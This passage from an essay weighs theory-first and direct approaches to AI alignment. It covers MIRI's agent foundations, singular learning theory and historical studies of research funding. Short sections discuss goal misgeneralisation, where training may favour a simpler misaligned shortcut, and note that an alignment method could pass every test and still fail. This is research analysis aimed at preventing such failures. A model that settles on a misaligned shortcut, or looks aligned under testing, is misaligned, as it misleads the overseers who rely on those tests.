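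MIRI's researchers also kept working on the faults that *Embedded Agency* had described in the standard model of an agent. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames do not take the boundary between an agent and its surroundings as given. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism describes how to reason when every hypothesis under consideration may be false, as is normal for a robot too small to represent the house it is in. Both are new ways of thinking about agents, but they don't provide a way to train a safe one.

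### What outside reviewers thought

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a funder that was beginning to support AI safety, tried to assess the quality of MIRI's research. MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months. Seven professors, a graduate student and four technical advisers, including Christiano and Amodei, shared the job of reviewing four of them. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

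Most reviewers found MIRI's work nontrivial but unimpressive, with one paper as an exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems was crucial to reducing AI risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI through deep learning within 20 years. Ten of those years have passed, and all the leading AI systems use deep learning.

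Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

However, the outside academics never saw the programme's best result, logical induction. It was still unpublished, and MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not the research had gone well, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion. The reviewers were unimpressed, but by MIRI's reasoning this doesn't show whether the research had gone well.

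In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, largely because one outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. The advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical on balance, but its staff now thought there was a much stronger case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

In his own assessment, published that year, Dewey agreed with MIRI that the existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying. But he gave only about a 20% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. Taking the alternatives into account, he lowered this to about 10%. He could not find a case of anyone using a complete mathematical description of reasoning to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI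 system, although such descriptions had existed since the 1960s.

He also took the theory's limited support among AI researchers as evidence against it, but he saw a difficulty with this argument. Few professional philosophers supported MIRI's decision theory, its work on how an agent should choose, yet he was fairly sure it was a major step forward for philosophy. He blamed social dynamics and poor communication for the philosophers' response. He didn't think these explained the AI researchers' response, because the technical advisers seemed to have understood the work.

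A 10% chance of being very helpful can be a good reason to fund a small programme. A commenter on *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quoted a portfolio argument from the researcher Victoria Krakovna, who thought MIRI's research was useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. Dewey did not object to MIRI trying, but his 10% estimate is an argument against requiring the whole field to solve MIRI's problems first.

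### MIRI's retreat

MIRI later scaled back its research twice, each time in a different programme. In December 2020 Soares wrote that a project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He was referring to the mostly private research that MIRI had begun in 2017, not to agent foundations. That research looked for a way to build alignable AI without gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of parameters that developers use to train neural networks.

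Soares could not tell whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Other researchers can learn very little from such a failure, and they could not diagnose it themselves because MIRI had kept most of the work private.

The second retreat did affect agent foundations. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. He thought it very unlikely that the field could progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and said that MIRI, like others, had made little progress relative to what was needed. One colleague disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the longer term.

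MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that the agent foundations team would leave and continue independently. It praised the team's "stellar work" but said that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team, and he set up a page where readers could pay for his research directly.

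A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) found it odd that MIRI wanted to halt AI development but would stop sponsoring research into problems it thought somebody had to solve, since people would presumably use the extra time to do something. The objection is a good one, because the founders had lost hope that the research would move fast enough, and a long pause would make slow research more useful.

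Opinions inside MIRI still differ about what the team achieved. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a sceptical reader asked which projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. Duncan Sabien, an employee giving his own opinion, called the team a "slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. He also said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. His evidence for the team's success is its influence on those discussions, which few people dispute, but Dewey was looking for something else.

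Theorists outside MIRI have carried on with related questions, including Wentworth and Lorell with their natural latents.

### How a simple solution can beat a better one

Sumio Watanabe has spent more than two decades developing singular learning theory, which covers models in which many parameter settings are equivalent, a case that ordinary statistics handles badly. Researchers at the organisation Timaeus and the geometer Murfet now work together to apply it to alignment.

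Around each good solution lies a region of similar settings. The theory gives every region a score called its free energy. A learner that follows the rules of Bayesian probability, updating its beliefs in proportion to the evidence, puts most of its belief in the region with the lowest score. After *n* training examples, when *n* is large, the score is approximately

*F* = *nL* + λ log *n*,

where *L* is the solution's loss, or average error per example, and the logarithm is the natural one. The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures the solution's effective complexity.

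Roughly, λ describes how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as we tolerate less error. If we halve the extra error we accept, the volume of acceptable settings near the solution shrinks by a factor of about 2 to the power λ, which is about a thousand for λ = 10 and about a quadrillion for λ = 50. A solution with a low λ sits in a broad basin, where many nearby settings do almost as well. In an ordinary statistical model λ is half the number of parameters, but in a neural network it can be much smaller.

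Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, while a more accurate but more complex one has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 50.

| Training examples | Score of simple solution | Score of complex solution | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 169 | 435 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 1,361 | Simple |
| 42,600 | 4,367 | 4,367 | About equal |
| 100,000 | 10,115 | 9,576 | Complex |

The simple solution is favoured as long as 0.01*n* is less than 40 log *n*, which is true until *n* reaches about 42,600. After that, its extra errors outweigh its simplicity. The change is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference between the scores. Adding a thousand examples at the crossover multiplies the odds in favour of the complex solution by several thousand.

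### From the formula to alignment

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, consider what would happen if the simple solution were misaligned and the complex one aligned. They find this plausible because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a shortcut that satisfies most of the training examples may be far simpler. Developers could then collect data for which aligned behaviour is the single best solution and still get the shortcut because they trained on too little of it. They could also bring the shortcut back later by compressing the network, for example to run on a phone, because compression tends to trade some accuracy for simplicity.

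Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat goal misgeneralisation as a mathematical problem. Two networks can do equally well in training while using different internal computations, so testing alone can't show that a network will be safe in new situations. Most current alignment methods, including learning from human feedback, work by changing the data a model learns from. The group wants researchers to find out how data produce structure inside a network, and how that structure determines behaviour in new situations. Researchers would first learn to interpret the structure, and later to shape it by choosing data whose effects they understand.

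The formula does not provide this ability. To use it, a researcher must know the losses and complexities of the competing solutions, and nobody can identify which of a language model's parameter settings count as aligned. The formula also assumes that the examples come from a fixed source, but in reinforcement learning a model's actions affect what it learns from next. The authors acknowledge that a useful theory has to cover this case, and that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

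Their experimental support comes from small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Carroll and colleagues trained one on a series of problems. In each, it saw several inputs and outputs generated by a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next output. The network could learn a general method that works for any such rule or memorise the rules used in training. It first approached the general method, which had the lower estimated λ, and then settled on memorising. The formula would suggest this order, from the simpler solution to the more complex one.

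In this experiment, though, the simple solution was the one most people would want. Researchers can't tell from a low λ whether a solution is safe, so they still have to find out what the network has learned.

Other experiments that the paper cites follow small language models through training. The models first learn which word tends to follow which, then longer phrases, and later how to continue repeated patterns and match nested brackets. Researchers used singular learning theory to help describe these stages after they had happened, which is easier than predicting what a much larger model will learn.

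### Whether the theory's limit describes real networks

The formula is a theorem about Bayesian learners given more and more data, and its advocates admit that real training may not end up where such a learner would. Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who likes the theory and has done related experiments, says in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the formula may fail to describe large networks even if they learn exactly as Bayesian learners do.

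Part of the trouble with applying the theorem to real networks is that it keeps the number of parameters fixed while the number of examples grows without limit. Real networks have so many parameters that, in the worst case, the theorem might not apply until the number of examples was exponentially large. Vaintrob says that, for realistic models, appealing to the theory's mathematical correctness is "true but boring".

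The theorem also depends on exact details of the loss. Suppose a network has a single setting, *w*. If the loss is *w*⁴, the bottom of the basin is unusually flat, and λ is 1/4. If the loss is *w*⁴ + 0.0001*w*², λ is 1/2, although the two curves look the same on an ordinary graph. With unlimited data, only the extra term matters, but it has little effect until there are roughly a hundred million examples. Until then, the formula for *w*⁴ alone gives the better prediction.

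Vaintrob argues that researchers can treat nearly flat directions as flat, as this example suggests, only if there is a clear gap between the effects they ignore and the effects they keep. He considers a learner that tries to write a large table of numbers, like those inside a network, as the product of two narrower tables. Whether there is a gap in this case depends on a list of quantities called singular values. In real networks these shrink gradually, in inverse proportion to their position in the list raised to a power of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. At a power of 0.4, the hundredth is still 16% of the first and the thousandth is 6%, so there is no obvious point beyond which to treat them as zero. Vaintrob reports that researchers who choose a cutoff anyway get even the general growth of the free energy wrong.

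He also cites a network trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. A different theory, borrowed from physics, predicts the network's free energy, and experiments confirm the prediction. The free energy comes mainly from many neurons whose weights behave like random draws from the same distribution, not from a basin around one special solution.

Vaintrob left out much of the mathematics and planned to write a more careful version. He says the example with the tables may be a poor model of learning in general, and that he would be happy to be wrong. He also admires much of the experimental work. With Nina Panickssery, he found that estimates of λ track the length of the algorithm a network has learned for clock addition. Garrett Baker and colleagues measured how a trained model responds to changes in its data. Vaintrob thinks such measurements come from thermodynamics and make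 sense whether or not the singular theory applies.

If he is right, Timaeus's instruments are good, but its explanation of why they work is wrong. That would matter little to a researcher studying a small network today, but it would be a problem for an engineer who wanted to use the same instruments on a much more capable model, because she would be relying on the explanation to judge when to trust them.

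### Good science, relevance and use

A theory can be good science and still be irrelevant to alignment, or be relevant for years before anyone can use it. Logical induction is good science because it replaced a long list of desired properties with one definition and came with a proof that the definition can be met. Watanabe's theorem is equally sound, but whether it explains real networks is a separate, unsettled question.

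Singular learning theory has a better case for relevance than logical induction because it concerns the kind of system companies are building and addresses goal misgeneralisation, which is on most lists of central problems. Logical induction would matter more if future AI systems reasoned explicitly in a way their designers had specified. People who expect deep learning to continue can hope only for a modest benefit from it, in the form of clearer concepts, and it is hard to say how much those have helped.

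Neither programme has yet given developers a standard way to align a model. The open invitation from Nanda's team to singular learning theorists suggests that the team knew of no such method in late 2025.

### What a lack of results can tell us

How much the lack of a usable method should count against a theory-first programme depends on what its supporters predicted. Suppose a funder thinks a programme has a 50% chance of being sound. If a sound programme had a 20% chance of producing a usable method in its first ten years, and an unsound one had no chance, then ten years without a method should lower the funder's estimate to about 44%. If supporters had claimed an 80% chance for a sound programme, the estimate should fall to about 17%.

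The MIRI-supported directions haven't produced a method yet, which is unsurprising given Soares's forecast of a century. But supporters of any slow programme, including a hopeless one, could offer the same defence. The longer they say a programme needs, the more important it is to find an earlier test that it could fail.

Singular learning theory is easier to test because it already makes claims about existing networks. Researchers could train a language model on data that reward an intended behaviour but also allow a misaligned shortcut. They would estimate the loss and λ of both the behaviour and the shortcut, and predict how much data it would take for the model to abandon the shortcut. Then they would change the data and predict the new switching point. If their predictions were right for models of several sizes, and more accurate than extrapolations of the training curves, that would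 be strong evidence for the theory. If the predictions kept failing, researchers could not explain the failures by saying that the theory needed more time.

Dewey suggested a test for agent foundations when he looked for a theory of ideal reasoning that had helped somebody predict, explain or fix a fault in a real system. One clear success would meet this test, for example if researchers used logical induction to predict when a model would misjudge its own later conclusions and ordinary testing did not predict it. A proof that no algorithm practical enough to run can keep the useful properties of a logical inductor would be strong evidence against agent foundations, or at least against the hope of building a safe agent from the theory.

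## What the study of science says about dividing research effort

A funder who has waited ten years for a theory to produce a usable method has to decide whether to keep paying for it. Governments face the same decision about science in general, with far more money involved. Several people have tried to settle it by tracing useful inventions back to the research behind them.

The American version of this argument grew out of the Second World War. Vannevar Bush advised President Roosevelt on science and ran the agency that mobilised science for the war, which supported radar, early computers and the Manhattan Project. Bush thought these directed projects were possible "only because we had a large backlog of scientific data" from basic research before the war (Mills and Mills, 2020). If he was right, a country that funds only directed research is using up its backlog without replacing it.

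### Working backward from twenty weapons

In 1965 the US Department of Defense set out to learn what it was getting for its research money. Raymond Isenson, an army colonel, directed the study, and *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) reports the results.

His teams took twenty recent pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile, a torpedo, a transport plane and a night-vision scope. They compared each with the older equipment it improved on and looked for science or technology that the older version had not used. Then they traced each novelty back to what they called research events. An event began when someone had an idea and ended when that person or a colleague first showed that it could work. The teams had about three months for each piece of equipment, and they documented 710 events.

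In 1957 and 1958, researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory found a new way to work out a satellite's orbit. A radio signal rises slightly in frequency as its source approaches and falls as it recedes, like the pitch of a passing siren. For a satellite moving at 7.9 kilometres per second, the shift is at most about 26 parts in a million, or 2,600 cycles per second on a 100-megahertz signal. The researchers showed that they could calculate the whole orbit from how the shift changed during a single pass, recorded with one small antenna. Existing radio trackers needed more than one pass, and telescopes needed a clear, dark sky. The method predicted orbits more reliably than the researchers had expected, and the military built it into a navigation satellite.

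Most of the events looked like this one. The teams classed 91% of them as research in technology and 9% as research in science. In 61% of cases the researchers had a particular military system in mind. More than 85% of the technological events happened after a group working on an application had defined the problem. The teams found very few cases in which recent undirected basic research, meaning research done only to extend scientific knowledge, had led to something used in a weapon.

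Basic research directed at a problem took a median of nine years to be used in a weapon. Some undirected research took twenty years or more.

Spending figures seemed to support the same conclusion. Between 1945 and 1963 the department spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology, while industry and other agencies spent about $6 billion in the same areas. If every dollar had been equally likely to improve a weapon, the department would have paid for about 62% of the events, but it had paid for more than 85%. Dollar for dollar, its research had been over three times as likely to end up in a weapon. This is some evidence that research aimed at a goal is more likely to serve it, though one would expect research aimed at weapons to contribute more to weapons than research aimed at something else.

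To check the method, Isenson had two teams study the same torpedo separately. One team investigated almost 40% more events, but its list included about 90% of the other's, and the two lists were similar in who had paid for the research and who had done it. So the results did not depend much on which specialists did the tracing. But both teams had the same instructions, so any fault in the instructions would have affected both. Most of the investigators also worked for the department whose spending they were assessing. One team reported that companies had been quick to supply records of their contributions, while government laboratories often lacked the staff, the files or the motive to do so.

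### The part of the past that nobody counted

The larger problem was that the teams counted only events after the Second World War, which left out most of the science that the weapons depended on. For example, the Johns Hopkins researchers used Newton's mechanics to calculate an orbit from a frequency shift, but the teams didn't count Newton's work as an event in the navigation satellite's development because it was too early.

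Isenson acknowledged that uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations and Ohm's law in the twenty systems would far outnumber the recent events, and that undirected research had been immensely valuable on a scale of fifty years or more. He warned readers not to draw any conclusion about the long-term value of such research from his numbers. He also pointed out that nobody could have invented the transistor without knowing the quantum theory of electrons in solids, however much they wanted a smaller amplifier.

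The starting date also affects the delays, because it excludes events that took much more than twenty years to reach a weapon. A comparison of nine years with "twenty or more" therefore probably understates both how long undirected research takes to become useful and how often it does.

Undirected research had also helped in ways that don't show up as events. It had trained the people who did the directed work, about nine in ten of whom had degrees in science or engineering. Scientists who wanted to observe phenomena in detail had built precise instruments, which engineers then borrowed. Many measurements that weren't made for any particular weapon also ended up in the handbooks designers consulted every day.

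Supporters of basic research still had reason to worry about how politicians would read the study. The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported at the time that an early draft called the contribution of recent undirected research "very small", and that the passage changed after the National Science Foundation and the White House science office expressed concern. The foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, then commissioned its own study.

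### Why the second study found the opposite

In *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), usually known as TRACES, researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology traced the origins of five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, the magnetic materials called ferrites, and matrix isolation, a way of trapping short-lived molecules in a frozen solid so that chemists can study them. They set no limit on how far back they looked, and some of their tracings begin in the 1850s.

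The tracing for ferrites, which early computers used for memory, starts in 1895 with research on crystal structure. It continues through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, often with gaps of many years, and the events are most frequent in the 1930s. It ends in the early 1950s with the first commercial use of the materials, in computers. Someone who funded crystal chemistry in 1895 could not have written a theory of change that ended in computer memory.

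About 70% of the events in TRACES were "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge without special regard for its use. These events were most common twenty to thirty years before the innovation. Mission-oriented research, done with a specific application in mind, tended to come later. By twenty years before the innovation, 70% of the non-mission events had happened, but only 38% of the mission-oriented ones.

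We can use these figures to estimate what the same researchers would have found if they had looked back only as far as Isenson's teams did. Of every 100 events, 70 are non-mission, and we assume for simplicity that the other 30 are all mission-oriented.

| How far back the researchers look | Non-mission events left | Mission-oriented events left | Non-mission share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 70 | 30 | 70% |
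| 30 years | 49 | 23.4 | 68% |
| 20 years | 21 | 18.6 | 53% |
| 10 years | 10.5 | 11.4 | 48% |

Counting only the last twenty years of events lowers the non-mission share from 70% to 53%, although the history is the same. Some of the other 30 events were development work, most of which comes late. If all 30 fell within those twenty years, the share would drop to 41%.

So the choice of window explains some of the gap between the two studies' results, as critics of Hindsight said. But 41% is still far more than the 9% that Isenson's teams classed as science of any kind, directed or not. Several other differences between the studies could explain the rest.

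The two studies stopped at different points. TRACES stopped when an innovation was introduced, while Isenson's teams followed each weapon through its development, when engineers do most of the small practical work. The subjects also differed. Isenson's teams studied weapons such as torpedoes, which improved on earlier models, while TRACES included the contraceptive pill, which had no such predecessor. We might expect new kinds of things to need more new science than better versions of old ones.

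The line between mission and non-mission research is also unclear. Filter theory, the mathematics of extracting a signal from noise, began with people who wanted to get more information out of radar but were not designing any particular radar. TRACES had a separate team for each innovation, and each team decided what counted as non-mission, so one team might have counted filter theory as non-mission and another might not. Singular learning theory would be just as hard to classify in alignment research.

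Finally, both studies gave every event equal weight, so the invention of the transistor counted as much as an improvement in the shape of a missile launcher. Isenson had hoped to measure the value of each piece of research but gave up, partly because engineers use one advance in many systems and partly because the advances in a weapon are worth more together than separately. A large number of events may therefore be worth less than one good theory.

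Each sponsor got an answer that suited it, which may also matter. The Defense Department paid mostly for directed research and the National Science Foundation mostly for undirected research. Medical researchers later had a similar argument. In 1976, Comroe and Dripps published a paper on the scientific basis for supporting biomedical research, and Smith (1987) returned to it in *Comroe and Dripps revisited*, published in the *British Medical Journal*.

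### Engineers who started too early

The individual projects matter more for alignment than the totals, because several began before anyone had the knowledge they needed. For at least three of the twenty systems, two missiles and the C-141 transport plane, the department approved development only after being assured that the necessary science and technology already existed. Isenson found that these assurances were wrong. For one of the missiles, Lance, about 41% of the research events happened after development had begun. For another missile, Minuteman II, the figure was 60%.

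He blames extrapolation. A designer judges what is possible from experience, and the more ambitious the system, the further it goes beyond that experience. When the designer has been too optimistic, somebody has to do the missing research in a hurry.

Advocates of direct attack could cite this as support, because the engineers started before they were ready, found out what they were missing and built the weapons anyway. If they had waited until they understood everything, they would have waited for years and might have studied the wrong things. But most of the gaps they ran into were manageable, such as the need for a lighter material or a more accurate gyroscope. The engineers on the Lance project understood what kind of thing they were building, whereas alignment researchers say they don't know what a goal is.

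The scientific contributions that paid off quickly are more encouraging for people who study existing neural networks. Isenson describes many of them as a "mop-up" effort. Engineers were already using a technology with some success but did not know in detail why it worked. Scientists then explained it well enough for the engineers to improve it. Noisy propellers led to research on cavitation, the formation of bubbles in fast-moving water, and then to quieter torpedoes. Rocket engines that burned unevenly led to research on combustion. Deep learning is in a similar state, since companies build working networks without knowing why they work. On this evidence, we should expect research on how those networks learn to pay off sooner than a theory of ideal agents. We can't tell from this history whether it will pay off in safety or only in better networks.

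Hindsight also contains good evidence for the middle position. Four bodies of science mattered most because so many of the weapons relied on them: information and filter theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion, and transistors and their associated parts. In all four, most of the research was independent of any specific weapon, but the people guiding it knew the design engineers' problems in detail. Having a specific application in mind did not by itself predict that anyone would use the result. It seems to have mattered more that the scientist knew what the engineers needed and the engineers knew who was working on it.

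Nanda's team asks for something similar in exploratory research, except that nobody on these projects had to find a proxy task within two weeks. A theorist of agency could also arrange this without giving up theory, by spending time with people who train models.

Some important scientific contributions came from people whom the experts of the day did not recognise. In a sample of these cases, Isenson's teams repeatedly found that the researcher's colleagues knew about the work but disagreed sharply about its merit, so the researcher broke with them, moved elsewhere and found a new funder. In at least four cases, the rejected idea eventually became the dominant technology. Isenson thought that a careful review of costs and benefits would probably have rejected all four, and he concluded that every field needs several independent sources of money. The cases show that a single panel of experts,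 however good, can block an approach that turns out to matter. They don't show that dissenters are usually right, because Isenson had no count of the rejected ideas that deserved rejection.

### A hundred researchers and two programmes

A funder can learn from studies like these, at best, where past advances came from on average. But a funder usually has to decide where the next researcher should go, and that depends on how many people already work on each approach. Philosophers of science, including Kitcher in 1990, have modeled this problem, and a small invented example shows the main ideas.

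Suppose a field has a hundred equally able researchers and two programmes that might solve its main problem. If *n* people work on a programme, its chance of success is 0.6(1 − e^(−*n*/20)) for programme A and 0.3(1 − e^(−*n*/20)) for programme B. With the same number of people, A is twice as likely to succeed as B. However many people join, A's chance can't exceed 0.6 and B's can't exceed 0.3, because the approach itself may be mistaken. The first twenty people bring a programme 63% of the way to its limit and the first sixty bring it 95%, so later arrivals add very little.

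If everyone works on A, the chance of success is 0.60. If sixty people work on A and forty on B, A's chance of success is 0.57 and B's is 0.26. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.43 × 0.74, or 0.32, so the field's chance of success is 0.68.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.64 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.68 |
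| 30 | 70 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 100 | 0.30 |

The best split is 63 to 37, but it beats 60 to 40 by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the field doesn't need to match it exactly. It does need some people on B, because the first person there raises the field's chance of success by 0.6 percentage points, almost thirty times as much as the hundredth person on A. If the two programmes were interpretability and agent foundations, a ratio of fifteen to one, roughly what McAleese counted, would give a 0.63 chance of success. But nobody knows what the real curves look like, so this number isn't a reason to hire anyone.

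The example also shows how sensible people can end up with a bad split. If each researcher joins the programme that is more likely to work, all hundred join A. Researchers who care about credit do better, even if none of them is trying to improve the field's chance of success. Suppose the members of a successful programme share the credit equally. Someone on A with 99 colleagues can expect 0.6% of the credit for solving the problem. If she moves to B alone, she can expect 1.5%, because although B will probably fail, she won't have to share the credit if it succeeds. People will keep moving until about 28 of them are on B and nobody gains by switching. The field's chance of success is then 0.68 again.

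This works only if people can wait for the credit. Alice, who gave up the harder problem in Wentworth's story, could not wait. If a field rewards visible progress every year, ambitious researchers will lean toward whichever programme produces papers fastest.

People may also abandon the second programme too soon. Zollman studied in 2010 how a scientific community can keep its diversity for long enough. In the example, suppose a few bad years lower B's ceiling from 0.3 to 0.2, so that B looks only a third as promising as A. The best split then moves only about five people, from 63 on A and 37 on B to about 68 and 32. If everybody leaves B, the field's chance of success falls from 0.65 to 0.60, and B may be hard to restart when A runs into trouble if the researchers have taken other jobs.

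### When splitting doesn't help

All of these gains depend on B succeeding in cases where A fails. With a split of 60 to 40, A succeeds in 57 cases out of 100, and B succeeds in another 11 where A fails. Suppose the two programmes share an assumption, for instance that a dangerous model will leave readable traces of its plans, and this halves the 11. Then the field's chance of success is about 0.63. If B succeeds only in cases where A also succeeds, the chance is 0.57, and the field would have done better to put everyone on A.

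A funder who wants a diverse set of research programmes should compare their assumptions rather than their superficial differences. Two teams may use different mathematics and publish in different places, yet both assume that future AI systems will be large neural networks like today's. Agent foundations and pragmatic interpretability share few assumptions, which is a reason to fund both, even for a funder who thinks poorly of one of them.

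A deadline can have the same effect. If B needs 25 years and the field has 15, B will not finish in time, and putting forty people on it instead of A reduces the field's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.57. When the deadline is uncertain, splitting people 60 to 40 between A and B is better than putting everyone on A if B has more than about a 23% chance of finishing in time. That threshold is fairly low because the forty people would have added so little to A.

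Splitting can also fail when a programme needs a minimum number of people. The formula assumes that the first person helps most. If no group with fewer than fifty members could achieve anything, splitting a hundred people 60 to 40 would waste the work of the forty. Research that needs large experiments could have such a minimum, but mathematical theory seems less likely to.

The model changes more if the two programmes are parts of one solution instead of rivals. Proving the last Weil conjecture, for example, took both a general theory and a trick from elsewhere. If both A and B must succeed, the field's chance of success is the product of their chances, and putting everyone on A guarantees failure. The best split is then 50 to 50 whatever the two ceilings are, because lowering a ceiling reduces the chance of success by the same proportion for every split. Someone who thinks alignment needs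 both a theory of goals and good engineering therefore has no reason to give theory fewer people just because it is more likely to fail. But the total chance of success in this case is only 0.15, which helps to explain why people who think both are needed tend to be pessimistic.

Researchers are also not interchangeable, and they learn from each other's programmes. A funder can't calculate a budget from a formula like this, but she can ask which of these situations she is in.

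### Missiles that miss

Both historical studies started with successes, such as a missile or a drug, and traced the research behind them. They left out research that led nowhere, so they cannot show how often directed or undirected research succeeds. Suppose directed research produced 90% of the useful events but made up 95% of all attempts. Each undirected attempt would then have been about twice as likely to succeed. Isenson considered studying failures but decided that they were too hard to define. The Navaho missile, for example, never went into service but yielded a great deal of useful technology.

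Navaho also differs from alignment in that engineers could learn from a failed weapon, as they had from exploding boilers, and build a better one. The three projects that began with false assurances turned out well partly because their engineers could discover what was missing by trying to build what they had promised. If Yudkowsky is right that there is only one critical try, an alignment project that starts with a false assurance may not get the chance to correct it.

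The two-programme example tacitly makes the same assumption, because B can rescue the field only if somebody notices that A has failed. Everyone at a test range can see a missile miss, but an alignment method might pass every test and still fail, and then developers would have no reason to turn to B. If people overlooked a third of A's failures, a 60–40 split would give a 0.64 chance of success instead of 0.68. If they overlooked all of them, B would add nothing. So some of the researchers on B might do more for the field by working out how to tell whether A has succeeded.

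## How limited time and automated research change the choice

The two-programme example divides a fixed number of people between two approaches, but a field also has to decide when to do each kind of work. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that the most useful kind of work changes as a danger gets closer.

Distant problems are hard to foresee. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later find that a different risk mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. Suppose one of ten problems will prove decisive, and nobody can tell which. A year of work on one of them now has a one in ten chance of being useful, while a year of work done once the decisive problem is known is certain to be useful. Ord thinks it quite plausible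 that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

Other work is more valuable when done early. If a field is heading the wrong way, an early correction saves more effort than a late one, and a person who learns a skill early has longer to use it. Ord thought an hour spent attracting people to the cause could well produce a hundred hours of work later. So he advised people to spend the following decade mostly on choosing a direction, building skills and organisations, and recruiting others, before concentrating on the risks themselves.

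This seems to favour people who want to build knowledge before attacking the central problems, but only some of their work is preparation in Ord's sense. Deconfusion may help a field choose its direction by showing which problems are real. Researchers who understand how networks learn could apply that understanding to whichever problem turns out to matter. Developing a theory of one kind of agent is riskier because companies may build something else, as happened with some of MIRI's early work on ideal reasoners.

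One reader of the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Ord's essay objected that early research teaches people things they could not learn by planning. The reader added that it attracts people who want to do research, instead of the talkers that discussion attracts. Ord had partly allowed for this by accepting some early research, but he valued it for helping the field grow and choose its direction.

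He based the timing of his advice on a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The decade he set aside for preparation ended in 2024, so by his reasoning the field should now be moving toward direct work, and faster if AI will arrive sooner than those experts guessed.

### Work that has to happen in order

Ord did give one reason to start technical research early. Some research has to be done in order, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. For example, Deligne's proof of the last Weil conjecture needed a new cohomology theory, which in turn needed schemes.

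Suppose a theory will take 100 years of researchers' time. Researchers can do 80 years of that work in parallel, but they must do the other 20 in sequence because each step depends on the one before.

| Researchers | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 28 |
| 100 | 20.8 |
| 1,000 | 20.1 |

Soares expects deconfusion to consist mostly of steps that must be done in order. If those steps take 20 years and the deadline is 15 years away, no amount of hiring will be enough. The field would have to start at least five years sooner or do the steps faster. By contrast, a hundred safety tests on a new model are easy to divide among a hundred people.

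Ord was less sure of this factor than of the others. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. People who start early may also spend those years on the wrong chain of steps. His argument supports early work on a theory only if the theory has many steps and there is good reason to think it is the right one.

### How much time there may be

*Broad Timelines*, which Ord published with Forethought in March 2026, compares forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a median date of 2030 for AI that can match the best human experts at almost any mental work. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord's own median is 2038, for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned. The three forecasts are for different events,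 which may explain some of the gap.

Each forecast is also much less certain than a single date suggests. Kokotajlo's 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, and Ord's runs from three years to a hundred. The forecasts that Ord collected do not show the consensus described by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said the consensus was that the next year or two is "crunch time for humanity", as Singh (2026) reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

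If a theory is useful only when finished before such AI arrives, a theory expected in 2030 loses about half its expected value on Kokotajlo's forecast. On Ord's forecast, a theory expected to take five years loses only a fifth, and one expected in 2038 loses half. Soares once expected the directions that MIRI supported to take a century at their previous pace, and Ord gives only about a 10% chance of having that long.

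Ord lists foundational research among the projects that take years to pay off. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after she accounts for the chance that AI arrives first. He suspects that people who work on AI risk neglect such projects because they are betting on an early arrival instead of just insuring against one. But in a later interview with Robert Wiblin, he agreed that work aimed at an early arrival has some advantages, such as being more concrete and more neglected.

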